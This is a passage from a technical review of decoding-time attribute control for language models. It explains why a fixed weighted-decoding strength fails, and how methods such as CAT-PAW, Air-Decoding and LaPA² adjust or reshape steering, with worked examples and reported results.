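See and colleagues also had people rate the settings, and the best weight depended on what the raters were asked. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version of the system for six turns and rated it on several qualities. For specificity, a weight of 4 gave the most engaging conversations, although the responses were somewhat less fluent and sensible. In a separate comparison, judges who picked the more interesting of two conversations preferred a weight of 4 to no specificity control 75.5% of the time,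 and a weight of 6 to no control 84.1% of the time.

For relatedness, See and colleagues first annotated 100 examples themselves and found that the chatbot ignored the user less often at a weight of 5 than at 0. But the crowdworkers rated the chatbot at weight 5 as a slightly worse listener, and its score for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41 out of 4. None of the four weights tested (−10, 5, 10 and 13) did better than leaving relatedness uncontrolled. See and colleagues suspect that they were more tolerant of slightly odd replies than the crowdworkers were. Developers who choose λ by reading outputs may have the same bias, so it is worth asking other people to rate a few settings, including λ = 0.

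### The alternative of training the control in

See and colleagues compared weighted decoding with conditional training, which fine-tunes the language model with the desired attribute level as an extra input. For specificity, the levels ran from 0 to 9. In the law example, moving from level 0 to level 8 raised word rareness only from 16.8% to 24.4%, but every reply was sensible, including "That sounds like a rewarding career!" at level 8. Judges found the conditionally trained chatbot more interesting than the one without specificity control 56.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the weighted-decoding version with about the same word rareness.

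Conditional training was clearly better than weighted decoding for controlling questions. Changing the level moved the share of replies containing a question from 1.4% to 97.7%, without the risk of producing strings of question marks. It failed for relatedness because the model learned only a very weak link between the level and its replies. Weighted decoding could always force the feature to appear, but it risked producing nonsense.

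Controls can also interfere with each other. When See and colleagues added a penalty for repeating word pairs from earlier turns, the rate of questions at the highest question setting dropped to 79.7%, because the penalty blocked common pairs such as "do you" and "what is". They restored the rate to 99.5% by applying that penalty only when ranking finished candidates. A strength chosen for one attribute alone may therefore be wrong when other controls are active.

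### What λ = 1 guarantees

Suppose that, for any unfinished text, the classifier gives the exact share of the language model's completions that have the attribute. Sampling at λ = 1 is then equivalent to sampling from the language model without the classifier and discarding all completions that lack the attribute.

To see why, consider what happens to the classifier's scores over a whole reply. At each step, the rule multiplies the token's probability by the score after that token. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 then divides by the score before it. Every score in the middle of the reply is thus a multiplier once and a divisor once, and these cancel. Only the last score and the first remain:

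P(text) × P(attribute | text) ÷ P(attribute) = P(text | attribute)

At other values of λ, the divisor at each step is no longer the previous score raised to λ, so the terms do not cancel. Yang and Klein avoided this departure from Bayes' rule by keeping FUDGE at λ = 1.

The guarantee is weaker in practice. It assumes sampling from the full vocabulary, so it does not hold for greedy decoding and is only approximate for FUDGE, which restricts sampling to the top 200 tokens. Classifier errors weaken it further. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) estimated the KL divergence between steered outputs and the exact λ = 1 target, where zero would be a perfect match. With a classifier trained by FUDGE's method, the divergence was 3.24 for toxic stories and 1.01 for one-star reviews. The paper's own training method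 reduced these to 1.11 and 0.55.

### Why other values have no such guarantee

A natural meaning for a higher strength is that finished texts should appear in proportion to

P(text) × P(attribute | text)^λ

For a finished text, P(attribute | text) can be interpreted as the share of readers who would say it has the attribute. If the attribute is happiness, a higher λ then favours replies that almost all readers would call happy over replies that only a majority would.

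To sample from this distribution one token at a time, the system needs the right score for each candidate token. Zhao and colleagues prove that this score is the average, over the language model's possible completions, of whatever factor multiplies P(text) in the target. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) use the same result in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. Here the factor is P(attribute | text)^λ, so the two rules are:

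- Correct score: the average of P(attribute | finished text)^λ
- Weighted decoding: the average of P(attribute | finished text), raised to the power λ

The first takes the power before averaging, and the second takes it after. They are identical at λ = 1, but at other values they usually differ and can rank tokens in opposite orders.

Suppose the language model gives tokens A and B equal probability. After A, the finished text is equally likely to have a success probability of 1 or 0. After B, the success probability is always 0.6. At λ = 2, the correct scores are:

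- A: 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.50
- B: 0.6² = 0.36

Weighted decoding instead squares the averages:

- A: 0.5² = 0.25
- B: 0.6² = 0.36

The correct rule prefers A and weighted decoding prefers B. The correct rule scores an option by how often two readers of the same finished text would both call it happy. Weighted decoding scores it by how often two separately written texts, with one reader each, would both be called happy, which penalizes A for being unpredictable.

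This penalty is misplaced because steering continues after A. At the next step, the classifier gives the bad completions a score of 0 and the system avoids them, so every text that begins with A succeeds. The next table follows the example to the finished texts.

| λ | Chance of A, correct rule | Chance of A, weighted decoding | Final success, correct rule | Final success, weighted decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
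| 1 | 45% | 45% | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 58% | 41% | 83% | 76% |
| 4 | 79% | 33% | 92% | 73% |

In this example, raising λ above 1 makes weighted decoding less successful, even with a perfect classifier, so a higher λ need not mean more control. The example is extreme, though, and in real sweeps accuracy usually rises with λ, at least at first.

The same reversal occurs without a classifier when a system raises the language model's own probabilities to a power. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compares a first token that has one completion of probability 0.40 with another that has two completions of 0.25 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favours the first token, by 0.160 to 0.125, but squaring each token's probability separately favours the second, by 0.250 to 0.160. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the mismatch to rescaling probabilities at every token instead of once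 over complete texts, and corrects it by weighting each partial text as it grows.

For an attribute that is either present or absent, such as a line of verse having ten syllables, P(attribute | text) is 1 or 0. Raising it to any power λ above zero leaves the correct score unchanged, so with a perfect classifier λ = 2 has no benefit. Weighted decoding at λ = 2 would still change the output, by favouring openings that the language model would complete successfully without further help.

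A system could use the correct score instead. Zhao and colleagues trained scores for a toxic-story target with an exponent of 10, although they had no exact samples to check the result against. But the correct score differs for each λ, so changing the strength requires retraining. Weighted decoding uses the same classifier for every λ, so the user can change the strength at any time.

Weighted decoding can also be justified one token at a time. Mudgal and colleagues consider a system that, at each token, maximizes λ times the expected gain in reward minus the KL divergence from the language model. They prove that the best choice multiplies each token's probability by e^(λ × expected reward). If the reward is replaced by the logarithm of the classifier's current score, the same argument gives exactly the weighted-decoding formula. So for any λ, weighted decoding optimally balances the classifier's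 score against drift from the language model at each token, with λ setting the weight on the score. For λ ≠ 1, it has no matching guarantee about the finished text.

### Why people still go above 1

The main practical reason is that classifiers often separate the candidate tokens too weakly. Laabid and Garg (2026), in *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning*, give the condition for one token to overtake another:

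λ > log(ratio of the language model's probabilities) ÷ log(ratio of the classifier's scores)

Suppose the language model gives a dull token ten times the probability of a happy one. If the classifier scores the happy token at 0.9 and the dull one at 0.3, the happy token becomes more likely than the dull one once λ exceeds about 2.1. If the scores are 0.55 and 0.45, λ has to exceed about 11.5.

Laabid and Garg use a FUDGE-style classifier to steer a model that writes chemical formulas for the ingredients of a target molecule. They argue that standard training often cannot produce a large enough gap between the classifier's scores. In a simplified model with two possible tokens, the classifier needs, for each opening, about ten texts that have the attribute even though they continue with the token that usually leads away from it. Such texts are rare, and their chemical data seldom contain that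 many. Conversation data are probably no better, since most openings of more than a few words occur only once.

A λ above 1 can correct for a poorly calibrated classifier, so it need not mean unusually strong steering. Suppose one token is truly three times as likely as another to lead to a happy reply, but an underconfident classifier gives scores with a ratio of only 1.32. Raising that ratio to the fourth power gives about 3. If the classifier understated every ratio in this way, λ = 4 would recover Bayes' rule.

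The correction has limits because a larger λ magnifies the classifier's errors along with useful differences. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a case in which two tokens are equally good but the classifier slightly overrates one of them. The error is small at each step, but it accumulates over a long text. If the classifier overrates the token by 5%, decoding with λ = 1 would select it about 205 times in 400 instead of 200, which is well within random variation. With λ = 4, decoding would select it about 219 times, nearly two standard deviations too many.

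If the classifier detects no difference between candidates, λ cannot create one either. In another of their examples, the classifier reacts one token late, so its score depends only on the text before the candidate and is the same for every candidate.

Training a better classifier is the more direct remedy. Laabid and Garg train theirs to keep a minimum gap between the right token and the token the language model ranks highest, which lowers the λ required. The necessary strength still varied from one target molecule to the next, so they dropped the single value and had their system choose λ for each target by looking ahead at the results.

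## Why one fixed strength fails across contexts

In conversations and stories, as with Laabid and Garg's chemical formulas, a strength that suits one case is wrong for the next. Wang and Demberg (2024) steer models with prompts instead of a trained classifier. They argue in *RSA-Control* that using one strength for every step constrains the text too much in some places and too little in others. At least five causes contribute to this problem, and they damage the output in different ways. Some come from the text itself, so a strength that changes from token to token could help. Others are errors in the classifier's scores, which no value of λ can correct.

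### Some positions need a grammatical word

Most sentences contain positions where hardly any words with the attribute would fit. After "The painting", for example, English usually needs a verb or a preposition. If λ is high at such a position, steering can still force in a word with the attribute.

*Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which PPLM steers GPT-2 to continue the opening "The potato" on the topic "military". PPLM's strength is a step size, which plays the same role as the exponent λ.

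| Strength | Continuation of "The potato" |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | It is the most popular vegetable in Europe. |
| 0.06 | The plant is the target of a "massive anti-pest attack" by China's government, then of an attack from the army. |
| 0.09 | It was "one of the world's first war weapons", and soon "it was war war for war". |

At a strength of 0.09, the text goes wrong after "one of the world's first". GPT-2's ten most probable next tokens include "vegetables", "crops" and "foods", but no military terms. Steering makes "war" the most probable token and brings "nuclear" and "weapons" into the list. The system writes "war", which makes the sentence false, and the text soon becomes repetitive.

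Military words fit much better at other positions. Another continuation mentions the main food source of "the British", and GPT-2's four most probable next tokens after that phrase include "army" and "navy" even without steering. Steering can select one of them with almost no loss of fluency.

The example shows that steering harms the text more at some positions than at others, but it does not rule out a good fixed strength. At a fixed strength of 0.06, the text was readable and had a military flavour, although the story was odd.

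### Unbalanced scores and attribute collapse

A high λ damages a grammatical position only if the classifier scores some attribute word well above the word that belongs there. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the opening "The painting" and the attribute "positive". Its classifier compares two language models, one trained on positive texts and one on negative texts. A token's score is its probability under the positive model divided by the sum of its probabilities under both.

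| Next token | Positive model | Negative model | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.909 |
| of | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.375 |

The classifier scores "of" below the 0.5 or so expected for a word that expresses no sentiment, and it scores "good" 2.4 times as high. At λ = 10, this difference multiplies the odds of "good" relative to "of" by about 7,000, so the output is very likely to begin "The painting good".

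When the control strength passes a critical value, fluency falls rapidly and the text becomes unusable, which Zhong and colleagues call attribute collapse. When they steered GPT-2 Medium toward positive or negative sentiment, accuracy was high at high strengths, but perplexity kept climbing. When they compressed the classifier's scores to narrow gaps like the one between "good" and "of", accuracy was still high and perplexity stayed within a stable range. This is good evidence that unbalanced scores contribute to collapse, although Zhong and colleagues say they have not established why the compression works.

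They also compared the 200 highest-ranked tokens from the language model, the classifier and the combined scores used for the output. At high strengths with the original scores, only about two tokens (1%) in the combined list also appeared in both of the other lists. With compressed scores, about 20 (10%) did. So after collapse, the system has almost no tokens to choose from that are both plausible English and suited to the attribute.

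Collapsed text takes two main forms. One is repetition, as in a negative film review that ends by repeating "wasted". The other is a string of rare words and fragments loosely associated with the attribute, as in a positive text from GeDi that included "Graceland blues Graceland blues".

Steering can reach high accuracy without a collapse in fluency. In the same experiments, GeDi and DExperts had nearly equal sentiment accuracy (94.2% and 94.7%), but GeDi's perplexity was 169.9 and DExperts' was 52.0. The loss of fluency was also smaller for news topics than for sentiment, which Zhong and colleagues tentatively attribute to a more balanced training dataset.

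Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, the paper that introduced PPLM, show how abruptly text can degrade as the steering strength increases. They steered continuations of the prompt "The potato" toward science at several strengths. At 0.04, the output was grammatical but scientifically dubious. At 0.05, it began with a potato chip "enjoyed in the laboratory experiment" and then repeated "experiment" until the end. They show only one text per strength, so the exact breaking point may be partly luck. The change is probably abrupt because language models tend to give a word a higher probability after it has just occurred several times, so each forced "experiment" makes the next one more likely.

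### Some attributes need more strength than others

Zhang and colleagues varied DASC's control strength and measured accuracy separately for each kind of attribute. A low strength gave perfect control over whether the reply was a question, but emotions needed a higher one. This is unsurprising, since they counted a reply as a question if it contained a question mark, while an emotion depends on the choice of words.

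The difference matters when a user requests both attributes at once, as in a happy question. With a shared λ, the output may be a question but not happy. Raising λ until the happiness is clear also strengthens the push toward a question, which was already strong enough. That extra push can reduce fluency for no benefit. Zhang and colleagues suggest a higher strength for emotion and a lower one for questions, but left testing this to future work.

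Gu and colleagues found large differences even between topics. For each one, they raised λ to the highest value that a system could take before its text degenerated. These were the limits for FUDGE on GPT-2 Medium:

| Attribute | Highest λ |
|---|---|
| Legal topics | 3 |
| Positive sentiment | 6 |
| Military, computers, politics | 10 |
| Science, space | 20 |

The limits are round numbers and should be read as rough estimates, but the highest is nearly seven times the lowest. A value of 10 would be far too high for legal topics but only halfway up the range for space. A badly chosen shared value therefore leaves one attribute missing from many outputs while causing broken text for another.

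Using a separate λ for each attribute would solve much of this problem, even if each λ stayed the same for every token. But it would require a lot of tuning. Trying five values for each of three attributes means testing 125 combinations, and Shin and colleagues point out that the number grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

A similar pattern occurs in diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked reply and fill it in over many passes. Their guidance scale works much like λ. In *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a controller that picks the scale during generation from 13 values between 0 and 3. They tested it on writing sentences with given keywords, changing a text's sentiment and changing its length. The controller balanced control and quality better than fixed scales did, and it learned a different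 schedule for each task. This supports the view that attributes need different strengths. It is weaker evidence that positions in a sentence do, because each pass of a diffusion model can fill in tokens anywhere in the reply.

### The attribute may not suit the context

Most tests of controllability are easier than real use. In the main DASC experiment, the requested attributes came from the reply a person had written, so they suited the conversation. A system could sometimes get the emotion right just by writing the most natural reply.

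Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a harder test. For each of 100 contexts, they requested all eight emotion labels in turn, which gave 800 replies per system. They left the requested gender style and the choice between question and statement unchanged. The table compares the results with those of the ordinary test. Human ratings are on a scale from 1 to 4.

| System | Emotion accuracy: ordinary test | Emotion accuracy: all eight emotions | Interesting: ordinary → all eight | Sensible: ordinary → all eight |
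|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 77.5% | 43.4% | 2.24 → 1.91 | 3.46 → 3.00 |
| Director | 86.7% | 61.9% | 2.25 → 1.62 | 3.26 → 2.27 |
| DASC | 86.1% | 65.4% | 2.37 → 2.08 | 3.28 → 2.82 |

All three systems lost accuracy and quality. Director's replies declined the most and were often ungrammatical, illogical, repetitive and long. In one example, someone feels guilty about not spending time with family, and the requested emotion is fear. Director's reply mentions being afraid that the speaker's parents would see "my wife and children and my children." DASC's reply is more sensible: "But I am afraid that my wife and children will worry about me."

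The problem also affects methods other than weighted decoding. CTRL, which learns attribute codes in training, lost more accuracy than either Director or DASC. The accuracy of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which was given the attributes as instructions in its prompt, fell from 56.9% to 30.0%.

Unsuitable contexts may not explain the whole drop. Emotions are very unevenly distributed in the original test set, while each is the target equally often in the harder test. Rare emotions such as fear therefore count for more, and the classifiers had fewer examples to learn them from. Zhang and colleagues also switched from sampling to greedy decoding.

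In a second comparison, Gu and colleagues steered toward positive sentiment after two negative openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", and 15 neutral ones such as "The book". Unsteered GPT-2 had an average positivity score of 27% after the negative openings and 51% after the neutral ones. At its best setting, PPLM raised these to 53% and 76%, but its output after a negative opening could contradict itself, as in "My dog died when I gave him a wonderful surprise gift!"

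Each additional topic keyword usually raised perplexity more after an odd opening, such as "The potato", than after a neutral one, such as "In summary". When FUDGE steered text toward politics, each extra keyword added about 26 points of perplexity after the odd openings and about 6 after the neutral ones. The increase was smaller after neutral openings in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered two systems and six topics.

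The evidence is mixed on how much steering toward positive sentiment reduces text quality. Neutral openings made the loss smaller for PPLM and FUDGE but larger for GeDi and DExperts. Gu and colleagues also changed the sampling settings for every system except PPLM, so these figures are hard to interpret.

### The attribute is already present

Many attributes need to be expressed only once or twice. A reply that begins "That's wonderful news!" is already happy, and a text about an experiment is already about science. A fixed strength keeps favouring attribute words for the rest of the text, which typically makes it repetitive.

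Dathathri and colleagues tested a simple remedy by switching the steering off after 20 tokens. With steering at every token, a text about a "potato chip experiment" ended in a long run of "experiment". With the cutoff and otherwise identical settings, the text continued in ordinary sentences about how such an experiment measures the conversion of food into a drug. The content was still strange, but there was much less repetition. The paper reports selected examples rather than an average over many texts, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

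Their topic controller was especially prone to this problem because it rewarded words from a fixed list at every step, although, as they explain, the aim was for a listed word to appear at least once. A classifier that predicts the attribute of the finished text should be less vulnerable, because its scores even out once the attribute is present. DASC and the extended version of Director benefit less, since they add logits and can keep steering strongly long after the attribute is present.

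### Two steps that no single λ can satisfy

The best strength varies across the examples so far, and a small calculation shows that sometimes no compromise value works.

Laabid and Garg's threshold is the value that λ has to exceed before an attribute word overtakes the language model's most probable word. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their scores.

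The example uses greedy decoding and covers two steps in a text that should be positive. At step 1, the text so far is "The painting", and the next word should be "of". At step 2, the text is "The painting of the harbour is", and "lovely" would express the attribute better than "old". The scores at step 1 come from Zhong and colleagues. The language model's probabilities at both steps and the scores at step 2 are invented.

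| | Favourite | Attribute word | Language model's probabilities | Classifier's scores | Threshold for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | of | good | 0.80 and 0.01 | 0.375 and 0.909 | 4.95 |
| Step 2 | old | lovely | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.60 | 7.60 |

At step 1, the language model assigns "of" 80 times the probability of "good", and the classifier's ratio is 2.42. To keep the sentence grammatical, λ has to stay below ln 80 ÷ ln 2.42, or about 4.95. At step 2, λ has to exceed ln 4 ÷ ln 1.2, or about 7.60, to express the attribute, so no fixed λ works at both steps.

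A compromise is the worst choice here. At λ = 6, the system would choose "good" at step 1, which is ungrammatical, and "old" at step 2, which is not positive. Using λ = 2 at step 1 and λ = 8 at step 2 would get both right.

Sampling makes the change gradual but does not remove the conflict. At λ = 4, which is below both thresholds, a system choosing between only the two words in each pair would still pick "good" over "of" about 30% of the time, and "lovely" over "old" only about 34% of the time.

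More generally, a fixed λ works under greedy decoding only if every threshold it should cross is lower than every threshold it should not cross. Longer texts have more thresholds, so this condition is harder to meet. The calculation proves that conflicts can occur, but experiments are needed to measure how often they occur in real text.

### What a changing strength can and cannot fix

Changing the strength at each token directly addresses two of the causes. The strength can fall where the sentence needs a grammatical word and once the attribute is present. It may also help when the attribute does not suit the context, by rising at the few points where an attribute word would fit. But some requests, such as a delighted answer to news of a death, may have no good solution at any strength. Differences between attributes mainly call for a separate λ for each one.

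Unbalanced scores are a fault of the classifier, and varying the strength between steps can only reduce their effect. In the two-step example, if a better classifier gave "of" a score of 0.60 instead of 0.375, the threshold at step 1 would rise from 4.95 to about 10.5. Any fixed λ between 7.60 and 10.5 would then get both steps right. Some apparent failures of fixed strength are therefore reasons to improve the classifier first.

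Other classifier faults are beyond the reach of any weight. Raising scores to a positive power widens or narrows the gap between two tokens but never reverses their order. If the classifier scores the wrong token higher, a larger λ makes the output worse, and the best available setting is zero. Three kinds of error have this character:

- **Words with several meanings.** The military word list that Gu and colleagues used includes "win", "tank" and "company". A text about a company that makes fish tanks can score well without being about the military at all.
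- **Stereotypes in the training labels.** A higher λ would only encourage the gender stereotypes in DASC's replies.
- **Too little training data.** Zhang and colleagues suspect that Director did badly on unsuitable emotions because its many parameters had overfitted the training conversations. Zhong and colleagues found that perplexity kept rising with λ when they had fewer than 500 training texts per attribute, even with compressed scores. With more than 1,000, it was stable.

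Even with a good classifier, it can be hard to tell when the strength λ should change. After "one of the world's first", GPT-2 gives military words a low probability because they do not fit, and λ should fall. After "My dog died", it gives positive words a low probability because the context is sad, and λ may have to rise to make the reply positive. A rule based only on the probability of attribute words would treat both cases alike.

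## Rules that follow position: CAT-PAW, Air-Decoding and later variants

A fixed strength λ does damage at the wrong positions. CAT-PAW (2022) limits this damage by changing λ from token to token, while Air-Decoding (2023) keeps λ fixed and reshapes the classifier's scores so that a high λ does less harm. LaPA² (2025) strengthens the attribute's influence as the text grows longer, and Palette of Language Models (2025) changes how several overlapping attributes combine.

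### CAT-PAW: scaling λ by the probability of attribute words

CAT-PAW, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, multiplies λ by a number f, which the system recomputes at every token:

P(token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far plus that token)^(λ × f)

The effective strength at that step is λ × f. Gu and colleagues call the part that computes f the regulator and built two versions of it.

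The heuristic version uses a list of keywords for the attribute. To compute f, it adds up the language model's next-token probabilities for all the keywords and divides the total by a threshold. Steering weakens when the total is below the threshold, because f is then less than 1, and strengthens when the total is above it.

There is also a cap on the strengthening. When λ is below the cap, the effective strength can rise as far as the cap. When λ is already above it, the regulator can only weaken the steering. (The printed formula has these two conditions the other way round, which contradicts the explanation beside it.)

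Suppose FUDGE is steering a text about potatoes toward the topic "military" with λ = 6. The threshold of 0.02 and the cap of 12 are the values Gu and colleagues used for this topic, but the probabilities and scores are invented.

| | After "one of the world's first" | After "the British" |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability of military keywords | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| f | 0.2 | 6 |
| Effective strength | 1.2 | 12 (36 without the cap) |
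| Ordinary word | crops: probability 0.20, score 0.30 | Isles: probability 0.15, score 0.50 |
| Military word | war: probability 0.001, score 0.90 | navy: probability 0.04, score 0.60 |
| Winner at a fixed λ of 6 | war | Isles |
| Winner with CAT-PAW | crops | navy |

In the first column, the classifier scores "war" three times as high as "crops". A fixed λ of 6 multiplies the odds of "war" by 3⁶ = 729, enough to overcome the language model's 200-to-1 odds in favor of "crops". An effective strength of 1.2 multiplies them by only 3.7. In the second column, the scores are closer together. The fixed λ multiplies the odds of "navy" by 3, short of the 3.75 needed, while a strength of 12 multiplies them by 8.9.

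The real output followed the same pattern. With CAT-PAW added to PPLM, the generated text described the potato as "one of the world's first major crops" and then as the main food of the British navy. The word "major" is on the military keyword list because it is also a rank.

The second version of the regulator replaces the keyword list with a small trained network, a single attention layer on top of the frozen language model. It predicts how relevant the next token will be to the attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1. No hand-labelled data existed for this, so Gu and colleagues automatically scored each word in Yelp and Amazon reviews, mainly by how characteristic it was of one sentiment. The network assigns a probability to each of ten ranges of relevance, and the prediction is the average of their midpoints, weighted by those probabilities. If the lowest range (midpoint 0.05) gets a probability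 of 0.6 and the highest (midpoint 0.95) gets 0.4, the predicted relevance is 0.41. Dividing this by 0.1, the threshold they used for FUDGE, gives f = 4.1.

### The sentiment test and the slope measure

Gu and colleagues tested both regulators on GPT-2 Medium with PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE as base methods. The task was to write positive continuations of "My dog died" and "The food is awful", with 50 samples of 50 tokens for each opening. They varied λ from zero to each method's highest usable value.

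The slope of a straight line fitted to a smooth stretch of each trade-off curve measures the perplexity added per unit of control. Positivity runs from 0 to 1, so FUDGE's slope of 72.5 means that raising positivity by ten percentage points adds about 7 points of perplexity. With the heuristic regulator the slope fell to 17.7, or less than 2 points of perplexity for the same gain. With the trained regulator it was 35.7.

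| Base method | Slope: fixed λ | Slope: trained | Slope: heuristic | Average positivity: fixed → heuristic | Average perplexity: fixed → heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 136.7 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 47.6% → 47.2% | 40.7 → 28.3 |
| GeDi | 82.2 | 60.5 | 36.5 | 50.3% → 52.1% | 51.1 → 49.5 |
| DExperts | 64.5 | 38.3 | 29.8 | 51.5% → 54.2% | 56.8 → 56.1 |
| FUDGE | 72.5 | 35.7 | 17.7 | 43.6% → 46.6% | 64.3 → 62.9 |

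The averages over all values of λ improved much less than the slopes. FUDGE's slope fell by three quarters, but its average positivity rose by only 3 percentage points and its average perplexity fell by only 1.4. The trained regulator changed these averages even less, to 45.5% positivity and a perplexity of 63.3. Only PPLM became much more fluent on average.

The slope can mislead because it ignores the height of the curve. A method whose perplexity rises from 40 to 50 has a steeper slope than one that stays at 60, even though its text is more fluent at every point. The result also depends on which part of the curve counts as smooth. The slope shows how quickly quality declines, but it should be reported with the averages.

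At FUDGE's best setting, the heuristic regulator raised positivity from 52.3% to 58.4% and slightly lowered perplexity. On a sentiment scale from −1 (conflicts with the request) to 1, human raters gave these texts 0.23, compared with 0.09 without the regulator, and fluency ratings barely changed. The benefit was modest, and most texts after these two openings were still far from clearly positive.

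The trained regulator did worse than the keyword list on slope with all four base methods. Gu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the automatic labels. They repeated the test with 15 neutral openings, and the heuristic regulator still reduced every slope, but by a smaller proportion. FUDGE's slope fell from 53.6 to 36.7. The smaller reductions may be partly due to the changed sampling settings.

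### When attribute words are improbable everywhere

The heuristic regulator reduces steering wherever the keywords are improbable, but the user may most want control in those places. How much this matters depends on which keywords are in the list.

For sentiment, Gu and colleagues put positive and negative words in the same list. If GPT-2 is likely to continue "The food is" with "awful", the keyword total rises and so does the steering toward a positive word. The regulator therefore measures how likely the next word is to express any sentiment, which is more useful than measuring how likely it is to be positive.

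For reducing toxicity, the list contains the words to avoid. Steering is strong when a toxic word is likely and has almost no effect otherwise. With this method, PPLM's average toxicity fell from 50.0% to 43.9%, and its perplexity fell from 30.6 to 21.9.

Topics are harder to handle because their keyword lists contain only words on the requested topic. In a text about potatoes, military words may be improbable at every position, so the text might never mention the military. A lower threshold compensates for this. For FUDGE, Gu and colleagues used 0.02 for military but 0.001 for politics, science and space. At 0.001, steering reaches full strength when the keywords have a thousandth of the total probability. They chose these values roughly, after fewer than three trials each on average.

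With these thresholds, the weakness did not show up in the results. In all 12 comparisons (six topics with PPLM and FUDGE), the texts produced with CAT-PAW contained more keywords on average and had lower perplexity. However, the keyword count favours CAT-PAW because it uses the same word list as the regulator. Human raters, who judged only the military texts, saw a small improvement. For FUDGE, the topic score rose from 49.6% to 51.9% and fluency from 3.57 to 3.73 out of 5.

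Using keywords also requires a suitable list, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge doesn't exist for a style such as clickbait. A dialog act such as committing to an action has much the same problem, since people make promises in ordinary words. Automatically generated lists are noisy. The sentiment list Gu and colleagues drew from reviews has "espresso" and "bedrooms" among the positive words and "pirate" among the negative ones.

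Zhong and colleagues make a different criticism, that CAT-PAW works poorly at high strength. They give no experiment for this and did not test CAT-PAW, but the formula supports their claim. The regulator multiplies λ by a fraction f, so the effective strength still grows in proportion to λ. In the potato example, "war" overtakes "crops" once the effective strength exceeds about 4.8. This happens at λ ≈ 4.8 without the regulator and at λ ≈ 24 with f = 0.2, so CAT-PAW only raises the λ at which the failure occurs.

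### Air-Decoding: compressing the classifier's scores

Zhong and colleagues developed Air-Decoding to prevent attribute collapse, the sudden loss of fluency at high strength. They keep λ the same at every token and change how the classifier computes its scores.

The classifier uses the same frozen GPT-2 as both its positive and negative language models, with a different attribute prefix for each. A prefix is a short series of trained vectors placed before the text. Air-Decoding replaces each probability p from these models with −1/ln p and then computes the score as before, dividing the positive model's value by the sum of both.

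Here is the earlier example of the next word after "The painting". The rows for "good" and "of" come from Zhong and colleagues, and the row for "enchanting" is invented.

| Next token | Positive model | Negative model | Original score | −1/ln p (positive, negative) | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.434, 0.217 | 0.667 |
| of | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.285, 0.334 | 0.46 |
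| enchanting | 0.000002 | 0.0000001 | 0.952 | 0.076, 0.062 | 0.55 |

The score for "good" falls from 2.4 times the score for "of" to about 1.45 times. At λ = 10, steering multiplies the odds of "good" by about 40 instead of 7,000. If "of" is 80 times as likely as "good" under GPT-2, the sentence stays grammatical up to a λ of about 11.9 rather than 4.95.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhong and colleagues used λ = 140 in their main sentiment test, and at that strength even a ratio of 1.45 would easily put "good" ahead of "of". The third row suggests another part. The original score depends only on the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so an extremely rare word can score higher than "good". The new score also depends on how probable the word is, so "enchanting" drops below "good", which changing λ could never achieve. Demoting rare words would also prevent strings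 of odd fragments, one of the two main forms of collapsed text.

The sentiment test used 15 neutral openings, each with 50 positive and 50 negative continuations. All the systems below steered GPT-2 Medium. Human ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Accuracy | Perplexity | Attribute (human) | Fluency (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 69.1% | 34.9 | 2.54 | 3.56 |
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.9 | 3.38 | 2.60 |
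| DExperts | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.51 | 3.02 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 26.7 | 4.03 | 3.96 |

For news topics, Air-Decoding reached 97.2% accuracy with a perplexity of 31.2, against 94.3% and 104.5 for GeDi.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the difference in fluency. In the sentiment test, Zhong and colleagues ran GeDi at a strength of 160 and DExperts at 2.4, while Gu and colleagues had stopped at 120 and 1.6 because the text degenerated beyond those values. The comparisons also show each system at a single setting instead of along a trade-off curve. The comparison described earlier, in which only the compressed scores kept perplexity stable as λ rose, is more convincing evidence.

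The compression has two drawbacks. In the toxicity test, it produced more toxic text than the original scores did, though the text was also more fluent. Variety also declined as λ rose from 10 to 140, with Dist-3 falling from 0.844 to 0.785. Zhong and colleagues attribute this decline to the increasing weight on high-probability tokens, which fits the demotion of rare words in the table.

### LaPA²: more weight on the attribute as the text grows

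Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LaPA²* (an earlier version called the method DTPA) that control by an attribute prefix weakens in long texts. With Air-Decoding, sentiment accuracy fell from 96.1% for 64-token texts to 89.1% for 512-token texts. Most of the loss was in the second half of the longer texts. When they judged the halves separately, 92.5% of first halves had the requested sentiment, compared with 74.9% of second halves.

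They trace this to attention. When a transformer predicts a token, it divides its attention among all earlier positions, in shares that sum to 1. If every position received an equal share, a 20-token prefix would get 20% of the attention in a sequence of 100 tokens but only 4% in one of 500. Attention is unequal in practice, but the prefix's measured share declined along a similar curve.

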